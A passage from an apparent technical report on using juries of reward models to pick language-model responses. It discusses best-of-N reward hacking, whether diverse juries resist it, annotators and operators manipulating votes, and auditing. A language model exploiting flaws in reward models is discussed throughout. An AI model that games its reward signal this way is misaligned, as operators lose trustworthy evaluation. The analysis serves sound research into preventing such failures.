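| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On two of the three sets, the best method ignored the reward model's score and picked the most typical response. Both models in this test are small, and a stronger reward model might do better. However, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that best-of-N, judged by expected reward, is vulnerable to reward hacking when N is large. It also proposes a selection method that penalises uncertain scores and does not get worse as N grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* finds that best-of-N is still vulnerable when judged by win rate, and proposes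 a different correction.

Another remedy, soft best-of-N, picks a response at random but favours those with higher scores. A response $i$ with score $r_i$ is chosen with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$. A large $\lambda$ makes the method almost the same as best-of-N, and a $\lambda$ near 0 makes every response almost equally likely. In experiments by Khalaf and colleagues, this kind of hedging reduced reward hacking. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time, and found only a modest benefit. No single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error.

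A slate of 16 responses, the size used in many of this report's examples, may already be large enough to cause problems when the reward model is noisy. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the training labels were wrong, about the rate at which real annotators disagree. Best-of-N got worse beyond 16 samples. Operators have to weigh this higher risk of reward hacking against the better chance that a large slate will include a rare compromise.

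### Whether a diverse jury is harder to fool

Freedman suggests that a jury may resist reward hacking, because a response that exploits a flaw in one juror would still need support from the others, and a diverse jury should dilute the flaw's effect. She did not test this. All her slates had ten responses, none designed to exploit a juror, and her experiments measured quality only by the simulated people's preferences.

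The argument is strong for flaws specific to one juror. If a response has a 20% chance of fooling each of thirty jurors, independently of the others, the chance that it fools more than half of them is about one in 20,000. Ballots also limit the effect of each error. A juror that wrongly gives a response a score of 50 can do no more than rank it first, but if the scores were summed, that one error could decide the winner.

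If the flaw is in the shared basis functions, almost all the jurors may misjudge the same response, and the chance stays close to 20%.

Earlier work on ensembles, which combine several reward models trained for the same purpose, suggests that sharing a network is a weakness. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two designs that need little compute. One uses a shared network with several linear output layers, and the other gives each member its own small set of adjustments inside the network, a technique called LoRA. A study that compared the two found the LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking. A low-rank jury has the structure of the first design, so an operator who wants protection from reward hacking might do better to build jurors on two or three different networks than to add more weight vectors to one. Kohli's results suggest that even then the jurors' errors would overlap considerably.

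The voting rule determines how many jurors a bad response has to fool. Under plurality, three of thirty jurors may be enough if the other 27 split their first-place votes among fifteen responses. Under a rule based on head-to-head majorities, a bad response usually has to fool about half the jury. The proportional veto core is the strictest, since two jurors can exclude a response. However, two faulty jurors can also exclude the best response.

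A method like caution could screen the slate before the vote, but it might remove legitimate responses. For instance, independent draws from current models rarely express traditional values, so a network trained on typical responses may flag those that do.

Freedman's argument is stronger when a language model is trained against the jury, because training makes any trick that works on the jury more common. A vote at inference time can only choose among answers that a fixed model has written, so it puts less optimisation pressure on the jury, though the pressure rises with the number of candidate answers.

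### People who answer strategically

A reward model ranks responses by the scores it gives them, regardless of which are likely to win, so it does not vote strategically. But the people whose comparisons train it may know how the system works, and they can give false answers to change the result.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to voting rules that return exactly one winner for every possible combination of ballots and allow at least three different responses to win. Under any such rule, some voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ballot, unless the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's favourite among the responses that can win always wins.

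The 23-juror profile from earlier sections shows how false ballots can change the winner. Under Borda, C wins with 25 points, B has 24 and A has 20. Nine of the ballots rank B first, C second and A third. If two of these nine people got their jurors to rank C last, C would fall to 23 points and A would rise to 22, so B, their favourite, would win with 24.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 10. Three people think a response deserves 3, 6 and 6, and the system takes the mean, which is 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, closer to their true rating of 3. If the system takes the median, the result is 6 whether that person reports 3 or 0. More generally, nobody can bring the median closer to their true rating by misreporting it.

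This protection applies when people rate a single response, but not when the system chooses between several. Suppose the system returns the response with the highest median, and the same three people rate a second response at 5, 4 and 7. Its median is 5, so the first response wins with a median of 6, although the first person prefers the second. If that person reports 10 for the second response instead of 5, its median rises to 7 and it wins.

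Manipulating a jury is harder than filling in a false ballot. People answer comparisons before they know which slates their jurors will rank, and the fitted weights apply to every later prompt. Someone who answers as though only equality mattered would change their juror's ballot on many questions, sometimes to their own disadvantage. Exaggerating their consistency doesn't help either, because it leaves the ballot unchanged. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters have less reason to manipulate if they don't know how others will vote or which rule applies, but warn that a system often can't rely on keeping this information secret.

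*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a definition that applies here. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by producing comparisons as though they had different preference weights, whatever data the other annotators supply. It is approximately strategyproof if the possible gain is small. A developer could estimate the gain by searching for the false answers that help a person most. An and Du warn, in discussing auctions, that such a search can miss the best deception and make a system look safer than it is.

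One person could also supply several jurors. Conitzer and colleagues discuss false-name-proofness, the property that nobody benefits from taking part under several accounts. At 20 comparisons per juror, someone could fill five of thirty seats by making 100 comparisons, and a sixth of the jury is enough to reverse many of the close votes discussed above. Checking identities would address this directly, and drawing jurors by lottery from a large pool would make it less likely that all five accounts serve on the same jury.

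### What the operator can change

The operator has more power over the result than any participant because the operator can adjust the jury, the slate and the voting rule. An operator can do this openly, as Freedman intends, or secretly to get a particular answer.

| Choice | How it can change the winner | What a record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors | Redrawing the jury until a preferred response wins | The pool, the method of drawing, and a random seed fixed in advance |
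| Slate | Leaving out a response that would win or affect the count | The generation prompt and every draw, including those removed |
| Voting rule | Choosing the rule after seeing the ballots | A rule announced before the vote |
| Tie-break | Numbering the responses so that the preferred one wins ties | The tie-break rule and how the responses got their numbers |

An operator can often get the response they want by secretly redrawing the jury. In Freedman's experiment, the response that compares a husband to a king won 41% of the mixed-jury draws on marriage under instant runoff. An operator who wanted that response would get it within three draws 79% of the time, and the final record would show a properly drawn jury and a correct count.

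The choice of basis functions is less visible but also matters, because it determines which differences between responses a juror can detect. The operator also sets the penalty on large weights and decides when to refit or retire jurors.

### What published ballots would let an auditor check

With the slate, the ballots and the rule, anyone can repeat the count and confirm the winner. An auditor could also recount the ballots under other rules, or without one response or juror, to see whether the winner changes. With records from many prompts, the auditor could check whether the same group of jurors keeps losing. Freedman adds that an auditor could use the records to find a language model whose responses get very high scores from a few jurors and poor ones from the rest, which may be a sign of reward hacking. A pooled reward model returns only one number per response, so it doesn't allow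 comparable checks.

Publishing the jurors' weights and the basis values would also let people check that each ballot follows from the scores. But the data would help anyone who wants to manipulate the vote, because it shows which contests are close and which false answers would tip them. It could also expose the participants, since a juror's weights amount to a profile of a participant's moral or political views. An operator could reduce both risks by giving the full data only to independent auditors, or by publishing it once the jurors are no longer in use.

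Even a complete record can't show that the ballots are accurate. If a flaw in the shared network leads all thirty jurors to prefer a bad response, the record shows a unanimous vote. Freedman warns that the appearance of democratic legitimacy could hide unrepresentative outcomes. To detect such a flaw, an auditor would have to ask the people the jurors represent to rank some of the slates, then compare those rankings with the ballots.
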